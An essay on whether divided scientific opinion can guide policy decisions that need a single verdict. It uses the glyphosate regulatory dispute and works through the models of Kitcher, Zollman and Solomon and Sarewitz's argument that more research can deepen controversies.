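# Whether science without consensus can guide policy decisions that need a single verdict

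## Consensus, dissensus and decisions that cannot be split

Public authorities rely on science when they license a pesticide, withdraw a drug or cap a pollutant, but they often have to act while competent scientists still disagree about the facts. Some philosophers of science think such disagreement may benefit a field. Disagreement is harder for regulators, because two laboratories can pursue rival hypotheses for decades without interfering with each other, but a regulator must either allow a weedkiller on the market or keep it off. Whether divided science can guide such a choice is a question for the philosophy of science, though much of the answer depends on decision theory and administrative law.

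Glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide, is a well-documented case. Monsanto began selling it as Roundup in 1974. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, brought together 17 specialists from 11 countries to assess five pesticides. IARC (2015) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" after the group found "limited" evidence of cancer in people and "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticide risks for the European Union, reviewed the question in the same period and reached a different conclusion. So did the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies hazardous substances, in 2017 and again in 2022.

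The EU approves the active ingredients of pesticides for fixed terms, and glyphosate's term was to end on 15 December 2022. The agencies were running late, partly because a public consultation had brought in so many comments, so the European Commission added a year. The assessment report ran to about 11,000 pages, more than twice the usual length according to EFSA's *Glyphosate*. In October and November 2023 the member states voted twice on a ten-year renewal. Neither renewal nor rejection won a qualified majority, the weighted majority of states and population that EU law requires. Denmark, Spain and Poland were among those in favour, Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). The Commission then had to decide by itself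 before 15 December, and on 28 November it renewed the approval until 2033.

In *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) compare the conflicting IARC and EU assessments of glyphosate, though they worked for EFSA and Germany's federal risk institute and so belonged to the EU side. IARC relies on published research and uses manufacturers' unpublished studies only where a regulator has already reported them. The EU assessors read the manufacturers' reports, which included five valid animal studies, two in mice and three in rats, that IARC had not considered. The two groups also weighed the human evidence differently. Some case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease, had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, but cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, had not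 confirmed the link. IARC thought the animal and mechanistic findings supported the association, while most of EFSA's experts thought the association was too weak to justify a classification.

IARC and ECHA reached different verdicts on hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at all. Like IARC, ECHA's committee judges hazard without regard to exposure, and it uses definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence that Tarazona and colleagues call similar to IARC's. The conflict is often explained by saying that regulators judge risk instead, which is how likely a substance is to cause cancer at the doses people actually meet, but this accounts only for IARC's disagreement with EFSA. Neither side is consistently stricter. Of 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed, the EU took the more severe view of 14 and IARC of 11.

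### Consensus and dissensus

Consensus is agreement on a claim among nearly all the relevant experts, though whether it allows any dissent is contested. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller reports Aviezer Tucker's view that a scientific consensus exists only where no expert dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict, since any large community will contain a few dissenters. A handful of scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and it would be odd to conclude that the field has no consensus. For him it is enough that institutions have adopted the view and that dissent has become marginal.

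Agreement also varies in depth. People can give the same answer for unrelated reasons, as survey respondents do, and Steve Fuller counts agreement as genuine only when a group reaches it through shared standards of evidence. A unanimous field can still be wrong. Miller asks us to imagine that every study finds passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies paid for every study. Before trusting the agreement, he would want it to hold among publicly funded researchers as well. This concern partly applies to glyphosate. When Tarazona and colleagues wrote, only one published study had tested the active substance by itself for cancer in rats, so both camps had to rely mainly on manufacturer-sponsored studies for their animal findings.

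Dissensus is lasting disagreement among competent researchers. It excludes disputes that new data will soon settle and doubt that an industry manufactures to protect its sales. The dispute over whether glyphosate causes cancer has lasted eleven years, despite several large additions to the evidence. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna published an experiment on 1,020 rats, which received glyphosate from before birth at doses starting at the EU's acceptable daily intake. It reported increases in leukaemia and several other tumours. Henderson (2026) reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that ECHA's committee concluded on 8 September 2026 that the experiment did not change its view. EFSA then had six months to reach its own conclusion, according to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*. Hindustan Times' *Bayer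 Clears Major Roundup Hurdle* describes a US government review of existing research, not yet peer reviewed at the time, that found a positive but inconsistent association between glyphosate and certain blood cancers.

The parties to the glyphosate dispute disagree about whether experts are divided. Lianne Sheppard, who organised a symposium of critical scientists in Seattle in March 2026, speaks of a conflict between "the scientific consensus and the regulatory perspective", by which she means a consensus that glyphosate does harm. A legal commentary, National Law Review's *Monsanto Wins First Roundup® (Glyphosate) Trial*, holds that virtually all authoritative bodies have found the opposite. The toxicologist David Eastmond, who sat on an international panel that judged cancer from dietary exposure unlikely, told FactCheck.org for *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence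 Not Clear-Cut* (2026) that the overall picture is "messy", which is the description that best fits the record. Each side can claim a consensus by choosing which experts count as relevant, and an official has to make the same choice before asking whether the experts agree.

Philosophers disagree about whether scientific dissensus can be permanent among reasonable people. Helen Longino thinks it can, because the two sides may start from incompatible background assumptions. Philip Kitcher denies it. Miriam Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, treats consensus as just the special case in which dissent approaches zero, and points to scientific progress made without consensus. If Kitcher is right, a regulator who waits for consensus will eventually get an answer, though perhaps long after the deadline, whereas if Longino is right, the answer may never come.

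### Believing, pursuing and accepting

Someone who asks a divided field for guidance may be asking what to believe, what to work on, or what to do. Belief is individual and comes in degrees, so researchers in the same field can believe a claim to different degrees without trouble.

Pursuit means working on a hypothesis because it may prove fruitful, whether or not one believes it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from judging how well it has performed so far. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, uses cases from astronomy, geology and maize genetics to argue that many disagreements that seem to be about which theory is currently best are really about which will be best later, or which addresses the most important questions. Cabrera argues similarly that both critics and defenders of string theory in physics confuse good reasons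 to believe a theory with good reasons to develop it.

Acceptance means treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, which may differ from believing it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition comes close: to accept a claim is to be willing to use it as a premise or a basis for action, though she limits this to cases where one's aims are cognitive. A regulator's aims are practical. (Laudan used the same word more narrowly, for a theory's record in solving problems.)

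A person can hold one of these attitudes toward a claim without holding the others. A toxicologist might think there is one chance in five that glyphosate causes lymphoma in people who spray it. She may spend ten years testing the idea, because few others have looked and a positive result would matter a great deal. On an advisory committee, she may also vote to treat glyphosate as a carcinogen, because she thinks wrongly clearing it would do more harm than wrongly restricting it. A colleague who also thinks the chance is one in five might work on something else and vote the other way. Since people who agree on the probability can vote differently, a split vote is poor evidence that committee members disagree about the facts.

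Scientists in a field can divide the labour when deciding what to work on, because nobody's choice of project binds anybody else. The Ramazzini Institute could feed its rats while American epidemiologists followed farm workers, without either group first persuading the other. If ten laboratories pursue ten hypotheses and nine fail, the whole field still benefits from the tenth. Lichtenstein recounts that Thomas Kuhn saw this as a way for the scientific community to hedge its bets.

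In research, one successful project can make up for several failures, but in regulation each person bears the consequences of the rule that applies to them. Suppose half the experts think a weedkiller causes cancer, and a regulator responds by licensing it on half the fields. Exposure falls by half. But if the worried experts are right, the restriction does not protect people beside the sprayed fields, and if they are wrong, farmers on the other half have needlessly lost a useful product. Splitting the action may still be worthwhile, for instance to limit the worst outcome or to learn from the comparison, but disagreement among experts is not a sufficient reason by itself.

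### What makes a verdict single

A single verdict is a decision, such as a licence, a limit or a ban, that binds everyone and cannot be divided among rival views. For example, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023), which renewed the approval of glyphosate, ends with the standard formula that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". It applied to a Luxembourg official who found IARC more convincing as much as to a Danish official who did not.

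The decision also had a deadline. If the Commission had done nothing by 15 December 2023, the approval would have expired, which would have amounted to a ban. The European Commission's *Commission Daily News* (2023) explained on the day of the second vote that a vote without a qualified majority counts as a lack of decision by the states, and that the Commission must then decide. The five governments that abstained therefore helped to hand the choice to the Commission.

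The effect of inaction depends on the legal default. In New Zealand, the Environmental Protection Authority decided in 2024 that no significant new information justified reassessing glyphosate, which left the existing rules in place. Campaigners challenged that decision in court. The High Court ruled in October 2025 that the authority had acted lawfully, and the campaigners dropped their appeal the following May, according to the authority's *EPA welcomes withdrawal of appeal of High Court ruling on glyphosate decision* (2026). Given the same science, inaction by officials would have taken glyphosate off the market in Europe but kept it on sale in New Zealand.

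Postponing a decision is also a decision, as the EU's handling of glyphosate shows. In June 2016 the European Commission extended the herbicide's approval for the second time. As the General Court of the EU sets out in *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), the approval would lapse six months after the Commission received the European Chemicals Agency's opinion, or at the end of 2017 if that came sooner. Farmers kept spraying while the Commission waited. The opinion arrived in 2017 and the Commission renewed the approval that December, but the dispute continued. The German foundation Aurelia Stiftung later challenged a one-year extension granted in 2022. According to the foundation, the General Court held in November 2025 that routine automatic extensions are unlawful. By then the extension had ended and a ten-year renewal had replaced it.

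### Verdicts that can be divided

Some decisions that seem to need a single verdict can be split into parts. The EU approves glyphosate as an active ingredient, but national authorities authorise each product that contains it. The 2023 regulation caps farm use at 1.44 kilograms per hectare a year and allows higher rates against invasive plants and outside agriculture. Member states must not authorise spraying to time the harvest, and must minimise or prohibit use in places such as parks and playgrounds. The approval lasts ten years, and the Commission may review it at any time. The United States has gone further with dicamba, another weedkiller, which drifts onto neighbouring crops. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved it for two growing seasons only, with a lower maximum rate and limits on spraying in hot weather, as Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course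 on pesticides?* describes.

So a regulator can often divide a policy by place, dose or stage. But these divisions may have nothing to do with the dispute, and a regulation with many conditions can still take one side on the point that divides the experts. The Commission, for example, set its dose caps to protect small plant-eating mammals, and on cancer it followed its own agencies.

The law also plays a large part in whether a decision can be divided. In principle, American states could each have required their own cancer warning on Roundup, and the different labels would have reflected the range of opinion. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrides state labelling requirements that add to or differ from those the federal agency has approved. The ruling made the warning a single national decision, although the toxicology had not changed.

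### Two short answers

When a decision needs a single verdict, policymakers can wait until the experts agree. Waiting has some merit, since evidence on glyphosate keeps arriving and a hasty rule can be hard to undo. But the default leaves someone worse off in the meantime, and The New Lede's *Scientists call for urgent action on glyphosate, citing strong links to cancer* reports that the Seattle scientists think the evidence is so strong that "no additional delays in regulation of glyphosate can be justified". Miller relays a further objection from Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, that officials who demand consensus before they act may be asking for more than science can provide, and put pressure on legitimate dissenters to keep quiet. Such a demand also rewards anyone who can keep a controversy alive. And if the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz is right that more research can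 give both sides of a dispute sound material, waiting may prolong the dispute.

Experts who disagree on one point can still know enough about others to guide a decision, so their disagreement does not leave officials free to choose as they please. IARC and EFSA both set aside the same two published experiments on glyphosate products as inadequate, and neither thought the human evidence strong. Much of the argument about lymphoma concerns people who handle the herbicide at work, while FactCheck.org found little evidence that the traces in food cause cancer. The Seattle group would object that it sees harm at exposures consistent with current patterns of use, and it may turn out to be right. Even so, the existing studies give officials a reason to treat a farm worker's exposure differently from a shopper's, which they would not have if they knew only that the experts disagree.

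## Why divided research effort can be good for science

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that fuels supposedly release. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry had replaced the theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks us to imagine that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the phlogiston theory has a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's 0.49, and then an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist is rational and hears the news, they all switch theories within days. Kitcher thinks a community that behaved like this would be badly run, because when the odds are so close, some chemists should be working on each theory.

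In Kitcher's view, separating belief from pursuit does not remove the puzzle. A chemist who wants true beliefs has no obvious reason to spend years on a theory she thinks is probably false, since work on a false theory tends to lead to more false beliefs. Her choice makes sense only if she cares whether chemists as a group reach the truth and is willing to do a less promising part of the work. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. They may have been unreasonable, but their work was good for geology.

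### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher formalises the argument with an example in which chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. If n people use a method, the chance that it produces the answer is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance that the method would work given unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra people bring the chance up towards p. He assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody has it. To keep the algebra short, he also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of learning the structure is the sum of the two methods' chances.

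Suppose there are ten researchers, k is 0.3, and p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. The community's chance of success then depends on how the researchers are divided between the two methods, as follows.

| On crystallography | On model-building | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
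| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

Crystallography is twice as promising as model building, but putting everyone on it gives the worst result in the table because each added researcher contributes less. The tenth crystallographer raises the community's chance of success by about one percentage point, while the same person would raise it by nearly eight as the only one working on models.

The best split is where one more person would add the same amount to either method. This gives n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where n is the number of researchers on the better method, N is the total number, p₁ belongs to the better method and p₂ to the other. With these numbers n is 6.16, so six researchers would use the better method. Splitting is better only when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN, which is more likely when the field is large, when methods respond quickly to effort, or when the methods are not too far apart.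 With only two researchers, the best choice is for both to use crystallography.

Researchers who each pick the method more likely to succeed will not arrive at this split. One person working alone has a 16 per cent chance with crystallography and 8 per cent with models, so all ten choose crystallography. Kitcher's remedy relies on researchers' vanity. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the winning method is equally likely to get it. With all ten on crystallography, each has a 5.7 per cent chance of the prize. Someone who switches to models has a 7.8 per cent chance, so researchers begin to switch. In this example they stop when eight are using crystallography and two are building models, which gives the community a 68 per cent chance of finding the structure. That is lower than with the best split but well above the chance when all ten choose crystallography.

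Vanity is not always enough to divide scientists among methods. Some methods may need a critical mass of people before they produce much. A scientist who switches to one alone then gains nothing, and a large field can get stuck on the favourite method. Kitcher suggests that an autocratic laboratory director can help here, because her graduate students switch when she does.

Kitcher's prize model assumes that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to succeed with a given number of people, which he concedes is an idealisation. On his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes work with Ryan Muldoon in which slightly weakening two key assumptions makes Kitcher's model, and a similar one by Michael Strevens, behave in qualitatively different ways. So it would be rash to rely on researchers' ambition to divide a field's effort well. The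 case for some division is stronger, since it needs little more than diminishing returns and a rival method with a real chance of success.

### How long a field should stay divided

Kitcher's chemists never have to agree on one method, because the discovery settles the matter. In many fields, though, evidence arrives gradually, and only for the methods people are using. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this situation in 2010, using an example from medicine.

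At the start of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria living in any of them, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers gave up on bacteria, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible organism, *Helicobacter pylori*, poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with success, and the authorities eventually fined him for it. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing their role in ulcers. Zollman estimates that about thirty years were lost because Palmer's study convinced too many people, and he finds no one who behaved badly.

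In Zollman's simulation, each researcher chooses between two methods whose true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499. Researchers begin with random opinions. In every round, each one tries whichever method currently looks better a thousand times, then updates on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. After ten thousand rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results did worst, and groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, did best. When the better method had an early run of bad luck in a fully connected group, everyone saw it at once and dropped the method, so nobody produced the results that would have shown the mistake.

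Like poor communication, stubbornness can keep researchers from settling on an answer too early. When Zollman gave the researchers in his model very strong initial opinions, the fully connected group became the most reliable, because its members kept testing their favourite option long enough to learn something. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly informed often had not agreed by the end. He concluded that a field benefits from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to prevent a hasty choice and then goes away.

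This conclusion seems safer than the ranking of networks, which changes with the model's settings. Temporary diversity is beneficial in many models of this type. However, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, a later comparison of ways to produce such diversity, points out that the same mechanisms do harm when a community then fails to agree quickly on a theory that works.

The ulcer case gives officials some warning about relying on expert agreement. Nearly all the experts had agreed too early, and Greek patients and their doctor had to live with a judgment based on that agreement. Zollman found that slower agreement is more reliable, but it may well come after a licence has expired.

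### Solomon's standard for dissent and consensus

Zollman's model gives scientists in a real field no way to tell whether their disagreement has lasted long enough. Miriam Solomon offers a test in *Social empiricism* (2001). She argues that scientific rationality belongs to communities and depends much less on how individual scientists think. A community is rational when it distributes its research effort well, and she judges the distribution by whether it leads to empirical success, such as predicting new phenomena, explaining known ones and controlling natural processes.

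Solomon replaces the word "bias" with "decision vector", meaning any factor that influences the direction of research. Empirical decision vectors lead scientists to prefer theories with empirical success. Examples are striking data and a scientist's fondness for data she gathered herself, which still leads her to prefer a theory with some data behind it. All other decision vectors are non-empirical, including pride, ideology, peer pressure, deference to authority, the elegance of a theory, and even birth order. Solomon thinks there are probably between 50 and 100 types. No non-empirical vector is good or bad in itself. The desire for fame, for example, can lead to better work or to fraud.

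She sets two conditions for distributing effort among theories that already have some empirical success. Empirical decision vectors should be distributed in proportion to the theories' successes, and non-empirical ones should be distributed equally. Suppose that in some year the acid theory of ulcers had three times as many successes as the bacterial theory. Then evidence should have drawn about three times as much effort to the acid theory, while prestige, habit and loyalty to teachers should have drawn equal effort to each. On her account, ulcer research went wrong if these non-empirical influences favored the acid theory, so that the bacterial theory lost more support than its smaller number of successes justified.

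According to Solomon, scientists' individual choices don't automatically produce a good division of research effort, so the people who fund research have to correct any imbalance. She asks individual scientists only to work on a theory that has some empirical success, whatever their motives.

Solomon holds that consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in its domain. If a rival later produces a success that the agreed theory cannot, the consensus should break up. Wylie (2008), in *A more social epistemology*, which introduces a set of papers on Solomon's book, notes that this view makes proper consensus a rare limiting case, and that two of the contributors discuss whether the claim is plausible. Roy (2022), in *A Brief Exposition of Miriam Solomon’s Social Empiricism*, takes the view to mean that funders should keep supporting both the mainstream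 theory and a rival as long as the rival has a success that the mainstream theory cannot account for.

### Whether anyone could apply it

Funders would need to know which non-empirical factors are influencing which scientists. Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, doubt that funders can find this out. Scientists often report the evidence that persuaded them but seldom mention ambition or deference, and those with ties to an industry or a religious group may hide those ties. Historians struggle to identify such influences even long afterwards. Solomon counts the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle* among the things that led Darwin to natural selection, and it is hard to see how a research council could increase or reduce that sort of influence as new evidence comes in. She admits that identifying decision vectors is among the hardest problems for her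 theory.

Rolin and Wray add that if individual scientists are too unreliable to be trusted with weighing theories, it is unclear why the individuals who run science policy would do better. A funder who only wants to keep research on a minority theory going can look at the theory's empirical successes and ignore everybody's motives, and needs no new theory of rationality to do so. If officials want to monitor the variety of viewpoints in a field, Rolin and Wray suggest using rough, observable proxies such as scientists' gender or ethnic background, though they grant that neither guarantees a different way of thinking.

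Roy objects to the other half of the scheme, under which funders should spread effort in line with empirical success, because nobody knows how successful a line of research will be until someone has done it. That seems right, but every funder has this problem, and Solomon can answer that past success is the best available guide.

Solomon infers that a theory of science should put no limits on pride or loyalty in individual scientists, because such motives sometimes spread effort usefully. Rolin and Wray's other objection, which matters more to a regulator, is that these motives can also lead a whole community astray. They prefer a view they take from the philosopher Michael Williams, that a scientist may hold a position by default but must defend or revise it when someone properly challenges it. She must also defend her non-empirical reasons, so if she favours a theory because it is simple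 and a colleague asks why simplicity should count, she owes an answer. A group can share the work of answering, but somebody has to be able to do it. Rolin and Wray find it hard to believe that anyone would call a specialty rational if everyone in it accepted a hypothesis that no single person could defend.

Solomon could reply that this describes good argument, while her subject is how to allocate research effort well. She may be right that scientists' motives don't matter for allocating effort. But scientists also testify before licensing authorities, and an official who must justify a ban needs reasons that survive questioning. A scientist can reasonably run an experiment because their laboratory has always worked on the topic, but that is a poor reason to give in testimony.

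### A standard that perhaps no theory has met

Solomon's model case for her test of consensus was plate tectonics, the theory of moving continents that eventually vindicated du Toit. She held that it had all the empirical successes in its field when geologists agreed on it. In *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), the historian Naomi Oreskes replies that arguably no theory in the history of science, including plate tectonics, has met that standard. In the 1960s the theory explained rock magnetism, sea-floor data, seismology and the matching formations on separate continents. But it did not explain some persistent features of the continents, and it fit poorly with what geophysicists thought about the structure and strength of the Earth's interior. Oreskes also objects that Solomon praises dissent without considering how people have used it as a political tool, for instance against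 the evidence that tobacco causes cancer and that humans are warming the climate.

Solomon answered her critics the same year. *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, a seminar presentation by Wesloh that borrows Oreskes's title, summarizes her replies. Critics charged that she had neglected historians who had already sought a middle way between rationalism and constructivism, and she responded that she was proposing norms for science. They also charged that her standard was impossible to meet. She replied that her goal was scientific success, not consensus, so it did not matter to her if full consensus is almost never proper. She also said she does not favour all dissent, but supports it when it produces empirical successes that other theories lack.

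Wesloh suspects that Oreskes read Solomon's standard for consensus too strictly, and quotes a 1994 article in which Solomon asked only that the chosen theory have "greater empirical success" than its rivals. But Oreskes correctly read Solomon's 2001 book, which says consensus is appropriate only in the extreme case where one theory has all the successes. The two standards differ a great deal in practice, since plate tectonics easily meets the earlier one.

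Under the reply about dissent, a group that keeps attacking others' results without producing any of its own gets no credit, so a funder can look at whether a group produces results. But a funder may not be able to apply this rule in time. Wesloh ends by asking how anyone can recognise productive dissent except in hindsight, and du Toit's would have been hard to judge in 1930.

### A portfolio and a verdict

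Even if Solomon and Kitcher are right about research, it doesn't follow that a regulator who faces divided experts should hedge too. Suppose the two approaches in the example of the ten researchers are instead two accounts of what a chemical does, with a 0.6 chance that the first is correct, a 0.3 chance that the second is, and a 0.1 chance that neither is. Each account calls for a different rule. A regulator who adopts the rule for the likelier account has a 0.6 chance of getting it right. One who copies the researchers, and puts 60 per cent of the population under the first rule and 40 per cent under the second, can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 48 per cent, of people to live under the right rule. Drawing lots between the rules with the same weights gives a 0.48 chance of choosing the right one. The 6–4 split raised the researchers' chance of success from 0.57 to 0.71, but it lowers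 the expected share of people under the right rule from 0.60 to 0.48.

The chances added up in the laboratory because one success was enough for everybody, but a family living under the wrong rule gets no benefit from the right rule in the next county. The regulator's figure is an average of the two rules' chances, so it cannot be higher than the better of the two. This holds even when one error would do more harm than the other. A regulator who thinks that wrongly allowing the chemical would be far worse than wrongly banning it may prefer the rule that fits the less likely account, but that is a reason to apply that rule to everyone.

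Kitcher's story also relies on a discovery that everybody can recognise. A regulator may not find out for decades whether a licence was a mistake, and it may never find out whether a ban was, because nobody is exposed any more. Zollman's researchers likewise failed to recognise the better method because they stopped using it and so got no more evidence about it.

Kitcher also considers a choice between two incompatible theories, rather than two methods, and compares putting everyone on the leading theory with dividing the community. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the leader and its rival are true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the leader, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so the expected gain is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the community divides, it may reach a point where one theory has solved its problems and the other has had a fair try and failed. That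 outcome is worth u₂, which is less than u₁, and the community reaches it with probability p if both theories have enough workers. Dividing is better when p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁. For example, if q₁ is 0.55, q₂ is 0.45 and p is 0.5, dividing is better as long as u₁ is less than five times u₂. Kitcher describes a large u₁ as a case where "the utility of immediate action is high", and he grants that dividing may not be better then.

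Regulators are often in that position, and the comparison also overstates the value of division for them. Kitcher scores an inconclusive result as zero, since the scientists are no worse off than before. But when an authority has a deadline, an inconclusive result means that the legal default takes effect, which leaves someone worse off.

A divided field helps a regulator in the longer run. A regulator that has to decide in ten years is much better off if the researchers split six and four, because they are then more likely to have found the answer by that time. But it should be careful about judging how promising each method is by how many researchers pursue it. If the example had twenty researchers, the best split would be eleven to nine, even though crystallography would still be twice as promising, so an official who took the near tie to mean even odds would be badly misled.

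### Waiting for consensus

Solomon wrote her standard for research funders deciding when they may stop supporting rival theories. If Oreskes is right that perhaps no theory has ever had all the successes in its domain, a regulator who waited for consensus in Solomon's sense might never act. An official planning for earthquakes in the 1970s, for example, would have had to ignore plate tectonics because the theory still had anomalies.

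In the dispute over glyphosate, each side has studies supporting it. If both sets of findings count as successes, Solomon's advice is to keep funding both lines of research. That is sensible, but it gives the European Commission no basis for deciding whether to renew glyphosate's approval when it expires.

Solomon's looser 1994 test, which requires the preferred theory to have more empirical success than its rivals, would let an official act sooner. It would also have justified the Greek authorities in fining Lykoudis, since the evidence against a bacterial cause looked much stronger at the time. Solomon has since written about medicine, where people must act before the research is complete. According to the abstract of Solomon (2022), in *Commentary from Miriam Solomon*, her 2015 book on medical knowledge recognises the importance of consensus in medicine and of the conferences doctors hold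 to reach it.

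## How more science can deepen a policy dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, who trained as a geologist and then worked for four years for the chairman of the US House of Representatives' science committee, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often gives each side of a political dispute better material to fight with. He thinks officials who cannot wait for experts to agree are usually mistaken if they hope that more studies will bring the experts closer together. He assumes that scientists discover real facts about the world, and he attributes the problem to their success at this rather than to bad science.

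Sarewitz's immediate subject was the quarrel over *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which Bjorn Lomborg used statistics to argue that the state of the environment was improving. Many scientists attacked the book. Sarewitz noticed that Lomborg and his critics both assumed the right facts would tell everyone how to act.

### Counting votes in Florida

Sarewitz starts with a factual dispute that ended in court, over who won the 2000 US presidential election. The result depended on Florida, where the first full count put George W. Bush about 1,800 votes ahead of Al Gore out of almost six million. The certified margin was 537. The count left out more than 175,000 ballots because they seemed to contain votes for more than one candidate or for none. The US Supreme Court overturned a ruling that would have allowed more recounts, and the contest ended 36 days after the vote with Bush the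 winner.

Sarewitz then imagines giving the job to a team of disinterested experts. Statisticians would model the voting machines' error rates, psychologists would look at confusing ballot designs, and materials scientists would study how the little squares of card that voters punch out behave under pressure. The experts would also have to decide what makes a vote valid, including whether to count what voters intended or only what they marked. Since many of the rejected ballots came from mostly Democratic precincts, everyone would know which method helped which candidate. The *Miami Herald* later sponsored a recount of those ballots and found that either man could have won, depending on the criteria. Sarewitz concludes that experts could not have settled the election as quickly or with as much legitimacy as the courts did.

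The example depends on the losing side accepting the courts' authority, as Gore did. After the 2020 election, judges rejected dozens of lawsuits and Georgia officials recounted the state's presidential ballots by hand, but Donald Trump and many of his supporters continued to deny that he had lost. So a legal procedure doesn't reliably end a dispute about facts either, unless people have agreed on the procedure beforehand.

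### Enough facts for every side

Sarewitz thinks environmental disputes resemble the Florida count more than people expect, and are much harder. He calls the problem an "excess of objectivity", meaning that the body of sound facts is so large and varied that opposing sides can each build a legitimate case from it.

He illustrates it with an argument that was common at the time: greenhouse gases warm the planet, warming makes extreme weather worse, and so cutting emissions will reduce the damage from storms and floods. In 2004, someone who doubted this could find respectable research against every step. Some climate scientists thought changes in land use also had a strong influence on the climate. Weather records from the past century didn't clearly show more extremes. Researchers who study natural hazards attributed rising losses to growing populations and building in dangerous places. Economists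 disagreed about how fast emissions would grow. Researchers in these fields hardly read each other's work. Climate modellers even used "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions, while hazard researchers used it to mean protecting people from the effects.

Sarewitz argues that when cause and effect are complicated, nobody can add up all the relevant facts, so everyone has to select, and people select the facts that bear on what they care about. This goes further than an accusation of cherry-picking because it implies that nobody can avoid being selective.

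Two decades later, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, measured something close to this by tracing the scientific papers cited in about 240,000 documents from US congressional committees and ideological think tanks. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers appeared in documents from both political camps, against the 12 to 13 per cent expected if citing had nothing to do with party. Many papers are cited only once and so cannot be shared. Among papers that committees had cited at least twice, 31 per cent were cited by both parties, against an expected 59 per cent.

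The researchers also compared documents with nearly identical titles. One pair, on the minimum wage, came from the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The two documents cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. Each could make its case without misusing a study, the Urban Institute by citing research on who gains and loses income, and the Employment Policies Institute by citing almost nothing except research on jobs.

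Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite any science as those from right-leaning ones, and the papers they cited were more likely to have passed peer review and to be among the most cited in their fields. Different goals don't always lead people to different research. Furnas said in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that Democrats and Republicans want different things from tax policy but cite some of the same economists. There was much less overlap on race, gender and climate.

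### What a discipline brings with it

Sarewitz thinks even scientists' training involves some of this kind of selection. He describes a plan by oceanographers at the Scripps Institution to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean. Biologists opposed it because the noise might harm whales. A report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers read the report as permission to proceed, and the biologists read it as support for their objection. The two groups had different concerns, and the report resolved neither.

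In his longer example, the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* in 2001 that genes from genetically modified maize had entered native varieties in Mexico, which had banned the modified crop. Those varieties are the original source of the world's genetic diversity in maize, so the finding threatened the biotechnology industry. Other scientists called the paper "trash" and accused Quist and Chapela of incompetence, and each side suspected the other of serving an outside interest.

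Sarewitz compares two scientists who commented on Quist and Chapela's paper. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said that they had stopped at a preliminary test and that the paper was worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between crops and wild plants, agreed that the second half was poor but thought the first half was well supported. She was interested in how the genes had arrived, apparently in American grain that was meant for animals but that people had planted. Parrott judged the paper by the standards of genetic engineering, which it failed to meet, while Snow wanted to know what had happened in the fields and could learn something about that even from a flawed paper. Sarewitz calls a scientist's discipline a sort of inescapable conflict of interest, because it remains even when all the money and ideology are removed.

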